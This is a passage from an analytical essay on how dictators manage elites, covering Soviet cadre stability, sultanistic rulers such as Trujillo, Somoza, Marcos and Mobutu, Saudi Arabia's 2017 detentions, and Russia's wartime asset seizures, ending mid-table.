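Gorlizki (2010) gives another reason for the policy in *Too much trust*. Soviet officials had always relied on personal relationships to get things done, and Brezhnev encouraged these ties after Khrushchev's reorganisations had failed. In the three regions Gorlizki studied, secretaries came to follow rules of seniority and mutual respect. Officials rose one step at a time, and a secretary could no longer promote a favourite ahead of more senior colleagues.

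These close-knit groups were harder to supervise from outside. Gorlizki and Khlevniuk describe Moscow's channels of control over the regions as clogged. Republic leaders promoted their own people and allowed much unofficial business, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships*. Ministries and regions often persuaded planners to lower targets during the year, then reported meeting them. In Uzbekistan, officials reported large amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and the state paid for it. Khrushchev had dismissed local leaders over the frauds of the early 1960s, but the main Uzbek investigations began only after Brezhnev died in 1982.

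The return to central ministries may also have made investment less efficient. *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms* (2025) compares the Soviet economy with a statistical estimate of how it would otherwise have grown. Its results suggest this effect but cannot rule out other causes. Soviet growth was already slowing in the late 1950s, so officials' job security was not the only problem.

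### How much discipline Moscow had lost

Brezhnev could still remove a republic's leader when he wanted to. In July 1969 he replaced the head of Azerbaijan's party with Geidar Aliev, a career officer in the security police, to break up a network of corruption. It is therefore hard to say how much control the centre had lost and how much it had chosen not to use. Officials elsewhere may have kept their posts because they maintained the political calm that Moscow wanted most.

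Kokosalakis doubts that a general theory of dictators and their allies can explain Soviet politics well. He thinks Gorlizki and Khlevniuk say too little about communist ideology and the planned economy. They treat ideology largely as a common language for the elite, yet the party repeatedly expelled careerists, and some expelled members killed themselves. If officials believed in the party, losing a post or membership meant more than losing privileges. Strict plans could also have pushed officials to protect each other, regardless of who was leader or how safe they felt.

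Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, showed that a leader could still replace officials on a large scale. In 1990, 88 per cent of the Central Committee's members lost their seats, slightly more than in 1939. But removing an established regional leader could provoke unrest. When Gorbachev replaced Kunaev with an outsider in December 1986, crowds protested in the Kazakh capital and the authorities used force to disperse them.

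## Dictators who personally owned much of the economy

Soviet leaders shared out control of factories that none of them could own, but some other twentieth-century dictators owned sugar mills, airlines and banks themselves or put them in the hands of relatives and friends. Rafael Trujillo ruled the Dominican Republic for 31 years, Mobutu ruled Zaire for 32, Ferdinand Marcos ruled the Philippines for 20, and the Somoza family dominated Nicaragua for 43. If elites overthrow rulers who take too much, it is surprising that these rulers lasted so long.

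### Sultanistic regimes

The political scientist Juan Linz called such governments sultanistic regimes, borrowing a term from the sociologist Max Weber. In the early 1950s Linz met Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile who had taught law in the Dominican Republic and later wrote a doctoral thesis on Trujillo's regime. In 1955 Galíndez told Linz that he feared for his life. Soon afterwards Trujillo had him abducted in New York, and he was tortured to death in the Dominican Republic. Linz, who had been studying Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain, concluded that Trujillo's regime was of a different type.

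In *A Theory of Sultanism*, Chehabi and Linz describe a ruler who governs at his own discretion, without regard for laws or an ideology. His collaborators obey out of fear and hope of reward. He picks them from his family, friends and business associates, and he can dismiss them at will. He runs the country like a huge private estate, taking public money, setting up monopolies and demanding payments from businesses.

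Under Franco, by contrast, the army, courts and civil service had their own rules and careers, so the state could outlast him. Stalin had more power than any sultanistic ruler, but he governed through a party with an ideology and did not raise his relatives to high office. Chehabi and Linz leave out Alfredo Stroessner, who ruled Paraguay from 1954 to 1989, because his party had its own identity. The party won the first free election after his fall.

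Chehabi and Linz argue that sultanistic rulers last as long as they don't need to build coalitions, and that a monopoly over important resources helps free them from that need. Sugar, oil and copper work well for this because a few companies or customs posts handle most of the money. Their argument is nearly the opposite of North, Wallis and Weingast's view that a ruler keeps the peace by sharing rents. But Chehabi and Linz also expect landowners and business people to resent the monopolies, and the regime to fall apart quickly once someone seriously challenges it.

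The concept of sultanism is easier to apply after a ruler has fallen. Chehabi and Linz acknowledge that the start of a regime's sultanistic phase usually becomes clear only in hindsight. The cases below are therefore better evidence of how personal ownership affected particular elites than of whether sultanistic regimes in general are fragile.

| Ruler | Who lost property or business | Who gained | Armed forces | End |
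|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trujillo, 1930–61 | Foreign sugar companies, Dominican rivals | Trujillo and his family | Under him and his relatives | Insiders shot him |
| Somoza family, 1936–79 | Other business owners, mainly after 1972 | The family and its associates | Under the family | Armed revolt with business support |
| Marcos, 1965–86 | Rival families, sugar and coconut growers | His friends and relatives | Professional, under a personal loyalist | Mutiny and mass protest |
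| Mobutu, 1965–97 | Foreign traders and planters | Mobutu, politicians and officers | Divided, with a favoured guard | Rebels backed by foreign armies |

### Trujillo's Dominican Republic

Trujillo grew up poor and once headed security at a sugar mill. He rose through an army that American occupation forces had created, and used it to take power in 1930. He began with monopolies on everyday goods such as salt, then moved into manufacturing. According to the Academia Dominicana de la Historia, he used the post-war policy of replacing imports with local products to enter new businesses. He moved into sugar late. *Rafael Leonidas Trujillo*, an online history of his mills, records that he acquired four from foreign owners between 1952 and 1955.

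In the best-known estimates, by the Dominican historian Frank Moya Pons, Trujillo controlled nearly 80 per cent of industrial production by the end of his rule, and his companies employed 45 per cent of the workforce. The state employed about another 15 per cent, so some 60 per cent of workers depended on him for their wages.

The figure for industry is plausible, because the state took over his companies after his death and so had some record of what he owned. Country Studies' *Traditional Manufacturing* reports that twenty-five of these enterprises still existed in the late 1980s. The employment figure is harder to believe, because most Dominicans lived in the countryside in 1961 and many worked their own small plots. That figure probably includes many seasonal cane cutters.

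On 30 May 1961 gunmen ambushed Trujillo's car and killed him. Several conspirators came from inside the regime. One was a lieutenant among his military aides. Another, General José René Román, headed the armed forces and had married Trujillo's niece. He had agreed to seize the government but hesitated too long. The conspirators' best-known grievances were personal. Antonio de la Maza joined because the regime had killed his brother to cover up its part in Galíndez's abduction, and the lieutenant resented Trujillo for forbidding his marriage.

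Insiders killed Trujillo, but there is little sign that they did it because he owned the factories. They also acted when he was under unusual pressure from abroad. In 1960 his agents tried to kill the president of Venezuela, and other American states imposed sanctions in response. The United States, which had supported him for most of his rule, put a special charge on Dominican sugar. Because Trujillo owned most of the mills by then, much of the loss fell on him.

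### The Somozas and the Managua earthquake

The first Somoza ruler, Anastasio Somoza García, was worth an estimated $60 million by the end of the Second World War. Country Studies' *The Somoza Era, 1936-74* lists textile companies, sugar mills, rum distilleries, the national airline and the country's only plant for pasteurising milk among his holdings. During the war, the government confiscated German property and sold it to him and his family at very low prices.

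He limited opposition from other wealthy families by letting them make money. In 1950 he promised the opposition Conservatives a third of the seats in Congress, some posts in the cabinet and courts, and constitutional guarantees of "commercial liberty". According to Country Studies, this won back limited support from the traditional elite, who then benefited from the growth of cotton and cattle exports. *Nicaragua*, a critical account from the 1970s, describes how the family both competed and cooperated with two other business groups, each built around a bank.

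An earthquake destroyed the centre of Managua, the capital, on 23 December 1972. *De-centring Managua* (Lee 2015) puts the toll at 10,000 dead and 250,000 homeless. Anastasio Somoza Debayle, the founder's younger son, put himself in charge of reconstruction. He fenced off the old centre, where much of the land belonged to wealthy people who did not depend on him, and encouraged building on the outskirts. American aid paid for new roads made of paving stones, and the Somoza family was the main producer of the stones. People close to the government knew where the city would expand and bought land there first. Chehabi and Linz report that Somoza himself bought cheap land and sold it to the state housing institute for a hundred times the price. An American relief grant paid for the institute's purchase, and nobody built any houses there.

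*The Red and the Black* (Dore and Weeks 1992) finds that by the 1960s and 1970s a wealthy family's support for the regime depended mainly on whether its businesses belonged to the Somozas' network. Somoza Debayle was less willing than his father or brother to share the gains of growth and disaster relief with families outside his circle. *The National Bourgeoisie in Post-Revolutionary Nicaragua* (Sholk 1983) argues that he used the state to reserve opportunities to accumulate capital for himself. *Time* also attributed his loss of the business elite's support to his greed.

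Of the four cases, this one best supports the idea that taking too much drives elites away, partly because Somoza did not choose when the earthquake would happen. But the evidence isn't entirely clear, because Lee points out that the opposition's businesses were thriving after the earthquake. Their owners complained that Somoza collected companies for control, since he could have made more money by running his existing ones better. That suggests they feared his growing power more than any loss of current income. Lee also thinks the new city, which separated rich from poor and had no real centre, helped unite the opposition.

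Business owners were slow to act on their anger. Many wanted to remove Somoza but keep his National Guard, which protected their property from revolution. They asked Washington to abandon him, and in 1977 the State Department told a business delegation that it would not. In January 1978 Somoza's agents murdered Pedro Joaquín Chamorro, a newspaper editor and the opposition's leading voice. Business leaders called a general strike, and some of them allied with the Sandinistas, a left-wing guerrilla movement. They also moved their money abroad. According to Sholk, $220 million left the country in 1978 and $315 million in the first half of 1979, when the economy produced less than $1.3 billion a year.

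The National Guard was Somoza's personal army and stayed loyal until the last days, so the elite could not replace him with one of their own. He fled in July 1979 only after a civil war. The business owners who had turned against him needed the Sandinistas' army to remove him, and the Sandinistas then governed without much regard for the owners' wishes.

Booth's *Socioeconomic and Political Roots of National Revolts in Central America* describes armed revolts in three of the region's five countries from the mid-1970s, so a greedy ruling family was not necessary for a rebellion. In El Salvador and Guatemala, however, the propertied classes stood together and the rebels did not take power. Dore and Weeks think division among Nicaragua's elite was the key to the Sandinistas' victory, but they trace that division to feuds that began long before the Somozas.

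### Marcos and his friends

Marcos won elections in 1965 and 1969 and declared martial law in 1972. He then denounced the old wealthy families as an oligarchy and gave much of their business to his associates. The Lopez family, which had backed him in 1965 and later fallen out with him, lost its electricity company and television network while he held one of its heirs in prison.

Marcos let his associates control exports without owning the farms. According to the Martial Law Museum's *It Takes a Village to Loot a Nation*, Roberto Benedicto ran the company that handled all foreign trade in sugar, buying it from growers at low prices and selling it abroad for much more. A levy on coconut farmers helped another associate, Eduardo Cojuangco, gain control of a bank and most of the country's coconut mills.

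The museum credits the state sugar commission that Benedicto led with 27 per cent of the country's dollar earnings. This can't have been typical of the period. Export figures in Boyce (1992), in *Of Coconuts and Kings*, allow a check:

| Share of export earnings | 1972–76 | 1977–81 | 1982–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| Coconut products | 21% | 19% | 12% |

The 27 per cent probably comes from a year of very high sugar prices, around 1974. By the 1980s the two crops earned less than a fifth of the country's export income, and Marcos had a smaller share of the economy to reward his friends with.

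Exclusion didn't always follow family lines. Anderson notes in *Cacique Democracy in the Philippines* that Cojuangco was a cousin of Corazon Aquino, who led the opposition that replaced Marcos. Her husband, Benigno, was Marcos's main rival until August 1983, when he was killed as soldiers escorted him from a plane. Many business people joined the protests that followed, including members of excluded families and managers whose companies were failing in a debt crisis.

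The officers who defected had a grievance over promotions rather than lost sugar mills. Marcos had made his former driver, Fabian Ver, chief of staff, and Ver's favourites blocked the promotion of others. In February 1986, after Marcos claimed victory in an election that many Filipinos believed he had stolen, Defence Minister Juan Ponce Enrile and General Fidel Ramos led a mutiny. Marcos had enriched Enrile, who helped to run the coconut monopoly, but that did not keep him loyal once he had lost influence to Ver and expected arrest. Crowds blocked the troops sent against the mutineers, and within four days the Americans flew Marcos to Hawaii.

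### Mobutu's gift of other people's firms

In November 1973 Mobutu announced that Zaireans would take over foreign-owned plantations, farms, shops and trading companies, a policy known as Zairianization. Most of the foreign owners were Belgians, Greeks, Portuguese and South Asians. Politicians, officers and officials received many of the businesses, and Mobutu took some of the best plantations himself.

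The owners whose businesses Mobutu seized had no troops in Zaire and could not join a coup, while the people who might have overthrown him were among those who gained. He used the seizure to maintain his bargain with the elite, much as Peru's General Velasco had used the landowners' estates. The benefits didn't last, because many new owners sold the inventory and let the businesses close. By 1976 the government was inviting former owners back.

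Mobutu's mineral income included a percentage of copper export sales, according to a description that Chehabi and Linz cite. He kept politicians dependent by punishing and forgiving them. Nguza Karl-i-Bond was foreign minister before he broke with Mobutu and went into exile. A court condemned Nguza to death, yet he later returned and became prime minister. Mobutu also divided the army and favoured a guard recruited largely from his own region. This protected him from coups but left him with soldiers who fought badly. He needed Western intervention to defeat rebel invasions in 1977 and 1978, and he had nobody to rescue him when another came in 1996.

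### Debt, foreign patrons and popular revolt

Debt can't explain all four falls. It hurt Marcos badly, and the Philippines stopped repaying its foreign loans in October 1983. Nicaragua's debts exceeded a year's national income in 1979, the year Somoza fell. But Trujillo had paid off his country's old foreign debt in the 1940s, and Zaire was in trouble with its creditors for two decades before Mobutu fell.

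The loss of foreign patrons is a stronger rival explanation, because all four rulers lost American support before or during their final crisis. Chehabi and Linz think such support had let these rulers avoid building coalitions at home. If so, this explanation partly overlaps with the one based on excluded elites, because a ruler with few allies at home is in danger when he loses foreign support. However, in Nicaragua, business owners turned against Somoza while Washington still backed him, and in the Philippines, Washington abandoned Marcos only after his own officers had.

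Mass protest or revolt was essential in Nicaragua and the Philippines. It played little direct part in Trujillo's death, and in Zaire the decisive force came from across the border. Only in Nicaragua is there a clear link between the ruler's business dealings and his loss of elite support, and even there the elite did not bring him down alone.

### Rulers who lasted and rulers nobody remembers

The cases of four long-lived dictators show that a ruler can take a large part of the economy and survive for decades. We can't judge from them how risky this is, because few people remember the rulers who tried it and fell early.

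In Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, the same family has ruled since independence in 1968. The first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, filled the main posts with members of his clan but did less than most sultanistic rulers to enrich his family. Chehabi and Linz hold him responsible for at least 50,000 deaths. In 1979 his nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew and executed him. Offshore oil made the Obiang family very rich from the 1990s. A French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of embezzlement in 2017 and ordered the confiscation of his Paris mansion. Obiang won another presidential term in 2022, after 43 years in power.

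Obiang has shared both the wealth and command of the security forces, but mostly with relatives, who would lose both if another family took over. This arrangement does not protect a ruler from his relatives, and Obiang himself took power by overthrowing his uncle. It may also depend on the country's oil economy. Foreign companies pump the oil at sea with few local workers, so Obiang can collect the income without a domestic business class to produce it.

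## Recent seizures of elite wealth in Saudi Arabia and Russia

Saudi Arabia's kings, like Obiang in Equatorial Guinea, used to share oil wealth and command of the armed forces with their relatives. But the Saudi royal family has thousands of members, and several of its branches had their own armed forces. In 2017 Mohammed bin Salman, the king's son, gained control of those forces and then made many princes and businessmen hand over assets. In Russia, prosecutors have taken hundreds of companies from their owners since the country invaded Ukraine in 2022. Neither campaign has led to a coup.

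### Saudi royal incomes before 2017

A November 1996 cable from the American embassy in Riyadh, made public through WikiLeaks in 2011, described how Saudi royals got their money. The main official source was a monthly allowance based on a person's place in the family. According to Lubin (2011), in *Obama and Wikileaks are Making Enemies in the Wrong Places*, sons of Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, received up to $270,000 a month, and the lowest-ranking member of the most distant branch received $800. The royal family costs the country $2 billion a year, according to the Tehran Times article *Royal family costs Saudi Arabia $2 billion a year*.

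A few senior princes took far more. Lubin reports that royals skimmed $10 billion a year from defence and infrastructure projects outside the normal budget. According to WL Central's *Grifters of 'Al Saud, Inc.'* (2011), the cable also contained a claim that "five or six princes" received the revenue from a million barrels of oil a day. Oil cost roughly $20 a barrel in 1996, so that would be about $7 billion a year, more than three times the total bill for allowances. The two sums may overlap, and both depend on what diplomats heard, since nobody outside the family could check the accounts.

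Kings also gave royals land, which they could keep or sell. Some princes charged foreign workers a monthly fee for sponsorship, and others borrowed from banks without repaying, according to a Reuters report that Khan (2011) reposted. The embassy put "royal family excesses" at the top of the country's priorities, Gulf News reported. King Abdullah, who ruled from 2005 to 2015, reduced some of these privileges but left the system in place.

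The most valuable privilege was control of a ministry. In *Fiefdoms and Bureaucrats* (2005), a summary of his research, the political scientist Steffen Hertog describes Saudi institutions as little "states within the state". Conflicts and deals between senior royals in the 1950s and 1960s produced ministries that barely coordinated with one another, though some were very efficient. Hertog argues in *Princes, brokers and bureaucrats* (2011) that these rivalries still shaped the state half a century later.

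Three of the fiefdoms had armed forces. Prince Sultan ran the defence ministry from the early 1960s until he died in 2011, and Prince Nayef ran the interior ministry, with its police and intelligence services, from 1975 until he died in 2012. Abdullah commanded the National Guard, a separate army that recruited mainly from loyal tribes, for more than forty years and then passed it to his son Miteb. Each prince controlled jobs and large contracts as well as troops. None could easily have eliminated the other two, so the arrangement resembled the case in the coup model where partners with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 all survive.

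### The events of 2017

Salman became king in January 2015, when Abdullah died. By then all three princes who had built the armed fiefdoms were dead, and their sons had less authority than their fathers. Salman made his own son Mohammed, then 29, defence minister. He made Nayef's son, Mohammed bin Nayef, crown prince a few months later and left him in charge of the interior ministry.

On 21 June 2017 the king removed Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince and from the interior ministry, and made Mohammed bin Salman crown prince. The following month he moved the ministry's intelligence, counter-terrorism and special forces units to a new agency that answered to the palace. On 4 November he dismissed Miteb as head of the National Guard. Within hours, security forces began rounding up princes, ministers and businessmen, and held many of them, including Miteb, at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh.

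The authorities called this an anti-corruption campaign. They accused Miteb of embezzling money, putting non-existent employees on the payroll and giving contracts to his own firms, including one for walkie-talkies and bulletproof gear, according to JURIST's *Saudi prince released from custody after reaching $1bn corruption settlement* (2017). If the accusations were true, Miteb used his armed fiefdom as a source of income. He left custody after about three weeks.

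A month after the arrests, the authorities had questioned some 320 people and were holding 159, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Most of the Saudi elite detained in corruption purge*. Most of the detainees had agreed to exchange assets for their freedom. The investor Prince Alwaleed bin Talal was freed in January 2018. The government never published the suspects' names or the evidence against them, Fortune (2018) reported. Human Rights Watch (2020) cites a New York Times report that the authorities physically abused detainees and that at least 17 needed hospital treatment. The settlements are therefore weak evidence of guilt.

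### How much the crown prince collected

In January 2018 the attorney general valued the settlements at more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion), according to The National's *Saudi anti-corruption settlements reach $107 billion*. He said they consisted of property, companies, securities and cash, according to Radio Farda. When the campaign officially ended a year later, the royal court also gave a total of about 400 billion riyals, but said it had recovered this amount. By then the commission had called 381 people, settled with 87 and sent 56 to the prosecutors, according to OER Live's *Saudi Arabia Collects $107 Billion as Prince Unwinds Crackdown*. The average settlement was therefore about $1.2 billion, close to the sum Miteb reportedly paid.

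In November 2020 the crown prince gave a smaller figure, saying that corruption settlements had brought in 247 billion riyals (about $66 billion) over three years, along with other assets worth tens of billions of riyals. The difference may come from how officials valued the companies and land. Detainees seeking release may have signed over companies at prices no buyer would pay. Without a list of the assets, nobody outside the government can check either total. Even the lower figure is roughly 9 per cent of a year's national output, and the higher is roughly 15 per cent.

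### What replaced the old shares

The government did not always remove the owners of businesses it took over. For example, it detained Waleed al-Ibrahim, the founder of MBC, the region's largest private broadcaster, and a state company took 60 per cent of the business. He kept the rest and remained chairman, so the state still relied on him to run the company.

The Public Investment Fund, the state's investment company, now holds much of the economic power that princes used to hold through ministries. In 2015 the king moved it from the finance ministry to a council chaired by Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs the fund. Its assets grew from about $150 billion then to more than $900 billion by the end of 2024, partly because the government gave it shares in the oil company Aramco. The fund builds new cities, owns large stakes in Saudi banks and mines, and more recently has invested in AI.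 In 2022 Alwaleed, whom Mohammed bin Salman had detained, sold the fund about 17 per cent of his company, Kingdom Holding, for $1.5 billion.

Many business families now depend on the fund's contracts and partnerships. They can still become rich, but their income is less secure than that of princes who usually kept their ministries. Income that stayed with one branch of the royal family for decades now depends on one man's continued approval. This makes the Saudi elite more like Soviet officials, whose privileges came with the job, except that Saudi businessmen can still own companies and leave them to their children.

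Princes have also kept some posts. By 2022 the crown prince's brother Khalid was defence minister, and cousins ran the interior ministry and the National Guard. These men were much younger than the princes who had founded the fiefdoms and owed their positions to the king and crown prince. The state withdrew some of the family's smaller benefits. In January 2018 the authorities arrested eleven princes at a palace and said they had gathered there to protest against having to pay their own electricity and water bills. The current size of the allowances is not public.

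The anti-corruption arrests continue, but those arrested are now bureaucrats. In one round in 2020 the alleged corruption came to 379 million riyals, according to Human Rights Watch, about a thousandth of the total the government announced for 2017. Semafor's *Saudi Arabia ramps up anti-corruption drive* reports that the anti-corruption agency now texts the latest number of arrests to phones across the country every month. Its writer thinks the 2017 detentions were not entirely about corruption, but does not see the bureaucrats arrested now as a political threat. This suggests that by 2026 the crown prince was policing his officials and no longer needed to break up rival centres of power.

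### Why no coup followed

Mohammed bin Salman did take control of the military and the security forces first, although he gained the National Guard only a few hours before the arrests. He had run the defence ministry for almost three years, and the interior ministry had lost its chief and its special forces over the summer. Miteb's dismissal then left no prince with an army he could use to protect the others. The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II followed the same order, building up loyal artillery before he attacked the janissaries.

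The detentions also made it hard for the victims to coordinate. The authorities took them by surprise, held them in one guarded place and bargained with each separately. Most of the businessmen had no troops. The princes had only the few months between June and November to respond, similar to the short time elites have in the coup models where the ruler's strength jumps.

Other explanations are plausible. The king signed the dismissals, so a prince who moved against Mohammed would have had to defy the lawful monarch as well as his son. According to the government, the council of senior princes that advises on the succession had approved the change of crown prince by 31 votes out of 34, though some members may have been afraid to object. The United States supported the crown prince, and President Trump publicly praised him two days after the arrests began. Many young Saudis liked seeing rich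 princes lose their privileges.

One case can't separate these causes, but the order of events is the best reason to think that force mattered most. Dismissing Miteb would have been an odd way to begin a campaign that was only about recovering money. The crown prince does not seem to have felt entirely safe afterwards, since in March 2020 the authorities detained Mohammed bin Nayef again, along with the king's brother Ahmed.

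### How Russian prosecutors take companies

Putin took property from powerful businessmen long before the war in Ukraine, including the oil company Yukos in the 2000s. But most rich Russians kept what they had acquired in the privatisations of the 1990s as long as they stayed out of politics. Since 2022 prosecutors have taken companies from many people who did stay out of politics, and from some who actively supported the government.

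Prosecutors first ask a court to transfer a company to the state. OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* (2025), an analysis from a Polish research centre, finds that courts nearly always agree, often at the first hearing, and that by 2025 they took only a month or two to decide. They took eight days in the case of the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto. The passage of time often doesn't protect owners either, because the Constitutional Court ruled in May 2025 that the time limit for challenging a privatisation starts when prosecutors discover the violation, even if the sale took place thirty years earlier.

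The Moscow law firm NSP added up the seizures between February 2022 and mid-2025 by legal ground. These are its figures as reported in The Moscow Times (2025):

| Ground for seizure | Value (billion roubles) | Share of the 3.9 trillion total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ownership or control | 1,539 | 39% |
| Corruption | 1,070 | 27% |
| "Ineffective management" | 622 | 16% |
| Faults in the original privatisation | 385 | 10% |
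| Extremism | 182 | 5% |

The categories don't quite add up to the total. Foreign ownership can include Russians who have a second passport or hold their shares through a company abroad. Putin can also decree "temporary management" of assets that belong to companies from countries Russia considers hostile. In September 2026 he put the Russian businesses of Auchan, Metro and Nestlé under a Russian company's management this way, the newspaper Kommersant reported. Another decree, from August 2026, lets the state take temporary control of refineries and other infrastructure that owners fail to protect from Ukrainian drones. It could affect up to 167 private sites, though UA.News' *In Russia, confiscations accounted for 40% of M&A value in 2026* reported that the government had not yet used it.

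The largest case so far concerns Vadim Moshkovich, who founded the agricultural company Rusagro. He had been a senator and was among the businessmen who met Putin on the day of the invasion, according to Mint's *Why is Russia seizing private businesses to bankroll its war in Ukraine*. Police arrested him in March 2025 on fraud charges, which he denies. In May 2026 a court ordered the seizure of his family's 49 per cent stake on the ground that he had illegally combined business with public service, according to The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) reported that the Interior Ministry valued the seized assets at 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion).

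### How much the state has taken

The exact total of Russia's seizures is unknown because the country has no central register of them and holds some hearings in secret. Official figures also conflict. The prosecutor general, Alexander Gutsan, told Russia's upper house that the state had recovered 2.5 trillion roubles in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia recovers 32 oil, gas, transport infrastructure enterprises in 2025*. But he had earlier told a staff meeting that it was more than 4 trillion, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *Русия национализира над 800 компании*. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has an interest in making Russia's economy look bad, put the total since 2022 at 6.5 trillion roubles in December 2025 and at 4.3 trillion in January 2026.

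The most detailed academic count of Russian seizures is *From original sin to war expropriation* by Burkhardt, Richter and colleagues, published in 2026 by Cedar, a research centre on Russia. It found that Russian prosecutors had claimed assets worth 4.99 trillion roubles between early 2022 and late 2025, of which 2.6 trillion belonged to people on the Forbes list of Russian billionaires. Billionaires also sold Russian assets worth more than 1.6 trillion roubles after the invasion. The study treats all these sales as involuntary, which probably overstates the pressure on some sellers.

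NSP's more recent figures bring the total to about 6 trillion roubles, not counting July and August 2025. The firm counted 3.9 trillion up to June 2025 and, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service, about 1.1 trillion between September and December 2025 and 980 billion from January to August 2026. The highest recent figure, more than 7 trillion, comes from the Ukrainian news site h.ua, a weaker source. OSW put the 3.9 trillion at about 2 per cent of a year's national output, so 6 to 7 trillion would be a little over 3 per cent. This is large for Russia, but as a share of the economy it is perhaps a third of even the lower Saudi figure.

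The value of the seizures may have peaked. NSP counted about 2 trillion roubles in the first eight months of 2025, twice as much as in the same months of 2026. One of its partners attributed the fall to the state already owning many of the largest companies. Prosecutors have turned to smaller targets, including former officials of any level of wealth, and courts heard 54 corruption claims in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 45 in the whole of 2025. Seizures can shrink while their share of the value of all Russian company deals rises, because ordinary deals have become rarer. According to the agency AK&M, that share was 7 per cent in 2024, more than 20 per cent in 2025 and about 40 per cent in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the market was at its lowest for that quarter in eight years.

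### Who received the Russian assets

More than 90 per cent of the seized assets that the state resold went to state corporations and Putin's inner circle, according to Leibniz IOS's *From Original Sin to War Expropriation* (2026), which summarises the Cedar study. The Rotenberg and Kovalchuk families, longtime associates of Putin, benefited especially.

Putin's associates often gain control of a seized company before the state sells it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Members of Putin's inner circle routinely handed control* (2026) examined the 50 largest seized companies that the state still formally owned and its property agency was due to sell. Structures associated with Arkady Rotenberg, a childhood friend of Putin, controlled at least 11, and three more had chief executives from his other businesses. People with ties to Dmitry Patrushev, whose father used to run the security service, headed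 ten. Former managers from the companies of two other billionaires close to the Kremlin ran three, bringing the total to 27 of the 50.

The state also sells companies cheaply. In 2024 it sold Rosspirtprom, the country's largest alcohol producer, for 8 billion roubles, a price industry analysts thought far too low. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that, according to an investigation by The Insider, the final beneficiary was Rotenberg. The car dealer Rolf went to Umar Kremlev, a boxing official whom Russian journalists have connected to the head of Putin's security service, according to Meduza (2025).

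When the state sells a seized company below its value, it shares rents with the buyer. The head of the state property agency says that 90 per cent of the proceeds from seized companies will go to the budget. If the state sells a company worth 100 for 40, the budget then receives 36 and the buyer gains 60. Russia's budget earned about 130 billion roubles from privatisation in 2024, up from 27 billion in 2023, according to OSW. That was less than half a per cent of the government's total revenue of 36.6 trillion, and by one independent count prosecutors seized companies worth roughly 1.1 trillion that year. Whatever officials intended, most of the benefit so far has gone to the new owners and managers.

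### Centralization or a reshuffle among loyalists

The Russian seizures give Putin more control over who may own a large company, but the income often goes to others. Courts once mostly respected the legal title of a businessman who had bought a factory in the 1990s. Prokopenko (2024), in *What's Driving Russia's Biggest Property Redistribution in Thirty Years*, argues that property now depends on personal approval instead of law. Putin has gained power over owners in general, while a few of them, such as Rotenberg, have larger holdings than before.

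Researchers disagree about how the seizures are changing the elite. The economist Andrei Yakovlev told iStories (2025) that they are creating a new one, while Burkhardt and colleagues conclude that they concentrate assets in the hands of people who were already close to Putin. The Novaya Gazeta Europe figures support Burkhardt and colleagues for the largest companies, where the same few networks appear repeatedly. Yakovlev is more convincing about who loses. In the interview *Nationalization Has Begun to Hit People Who Seemed to Have "Protection"* (Yakovlev and Rybakova 2025), he warned that even elites close to Putin might no longer be safe, and Moshkovich lost Rusagro the following year.

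It's also unclear how far Putin directs the process. The Cedar study finds pressure both from above, to punish disloyalty and raise money for the war, and from below, where ambitious prosecutors and regional rivals choose targets for their own reasons. Historians similarly dispute whether Stalin or his regional secretaries drove the arrests of 1937. In July 2026 Gutsan dismissed the official who had led the seizures, according to The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026). That could mean the Kremlin wanted more control over the campaign, or only that a new prosecutor general wanted to choose his own staff. Burkhardt and colleagues see no sign that Putin has lost control over the largest transfers.

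Loyalists also compete with each other. OSW reports that Rotenberg was interested in the wine company Kuban-Vino, which the state bank Rosselkhozbank controlled, while the bank wanted the French company Danone's former assets, which had gone to the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. Putin has settled such conflicts so far. A ruler can make himself indispensable to his supporters by settling their disputes, but only if he has enough other assets to compensate the losers. Yakovlev told the Wall Street Journal that the groups closest to the Kremlin are fighting over a shrinking pie.

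### Why Russian owners submitted

bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* (2026), citing the Cedar study, reports that owners successfully defended their assets in only five of some 170 cases. The coal and fertiliser billionaire Andrei Melnichenko kept his energy company after giving an undisclosed sum to charity, much as the Saudi detainees paid for their freedom. The state arms corporation Rostec wanted a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo, but the plant's owners won their appeal. OSW thinks this may reflect other insiders' annoyance at Rostec's expansion, so the owners may have had powerful help.

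Most billionaires have not lost anything. The Cedar study found that the state had seized, tried to seize or forced the sale of assets belonging to 12 per cent of the people on the 2021–2023 Forbes lists, a risk of roughly 3 per cent a year over about four years. In the selectorate example with 100 supporters, a permanent 3 per cent yearly chance of losing one's place raises the ruler's total bill only from 11 to about 14. He gains if he can take more than that increase from the few who lose their places. The calculation probably overstates his gain, because supporters may fear that the risk will rise.

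Western sanctions have also made it harder for Russian billionaires to leave. A businessman who fears for his property would normally move his money abroad, but many have lost access to their homes and accounts in Europe. *Russia's Oligarchs Must Walk a Wartime Tightrope to Keep Their Fortunes* (Khachaturov, 2025) describes them as facing problems both at home and in the West.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with his own army, the Wagner group, led the only armed challenge to Putin in these years. Wagner fought in Ukraine and received about 86 billion roubles from the state in a year, according to Putin. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independent command. He seized the army's headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow, then called off the advance the same day. Two months later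 he died in a plane crash. Prigozhin rebelled when he was about to lose his troops, while dozens of owners who lost only their companies went to court. This contrast fits North, Wallis and Weingast's theory well, although he may also have acted out of anger at the defence minister's conduct of the war.

### The two cases compared

| | Saudi Arabia | Russia |
|---|---|---|
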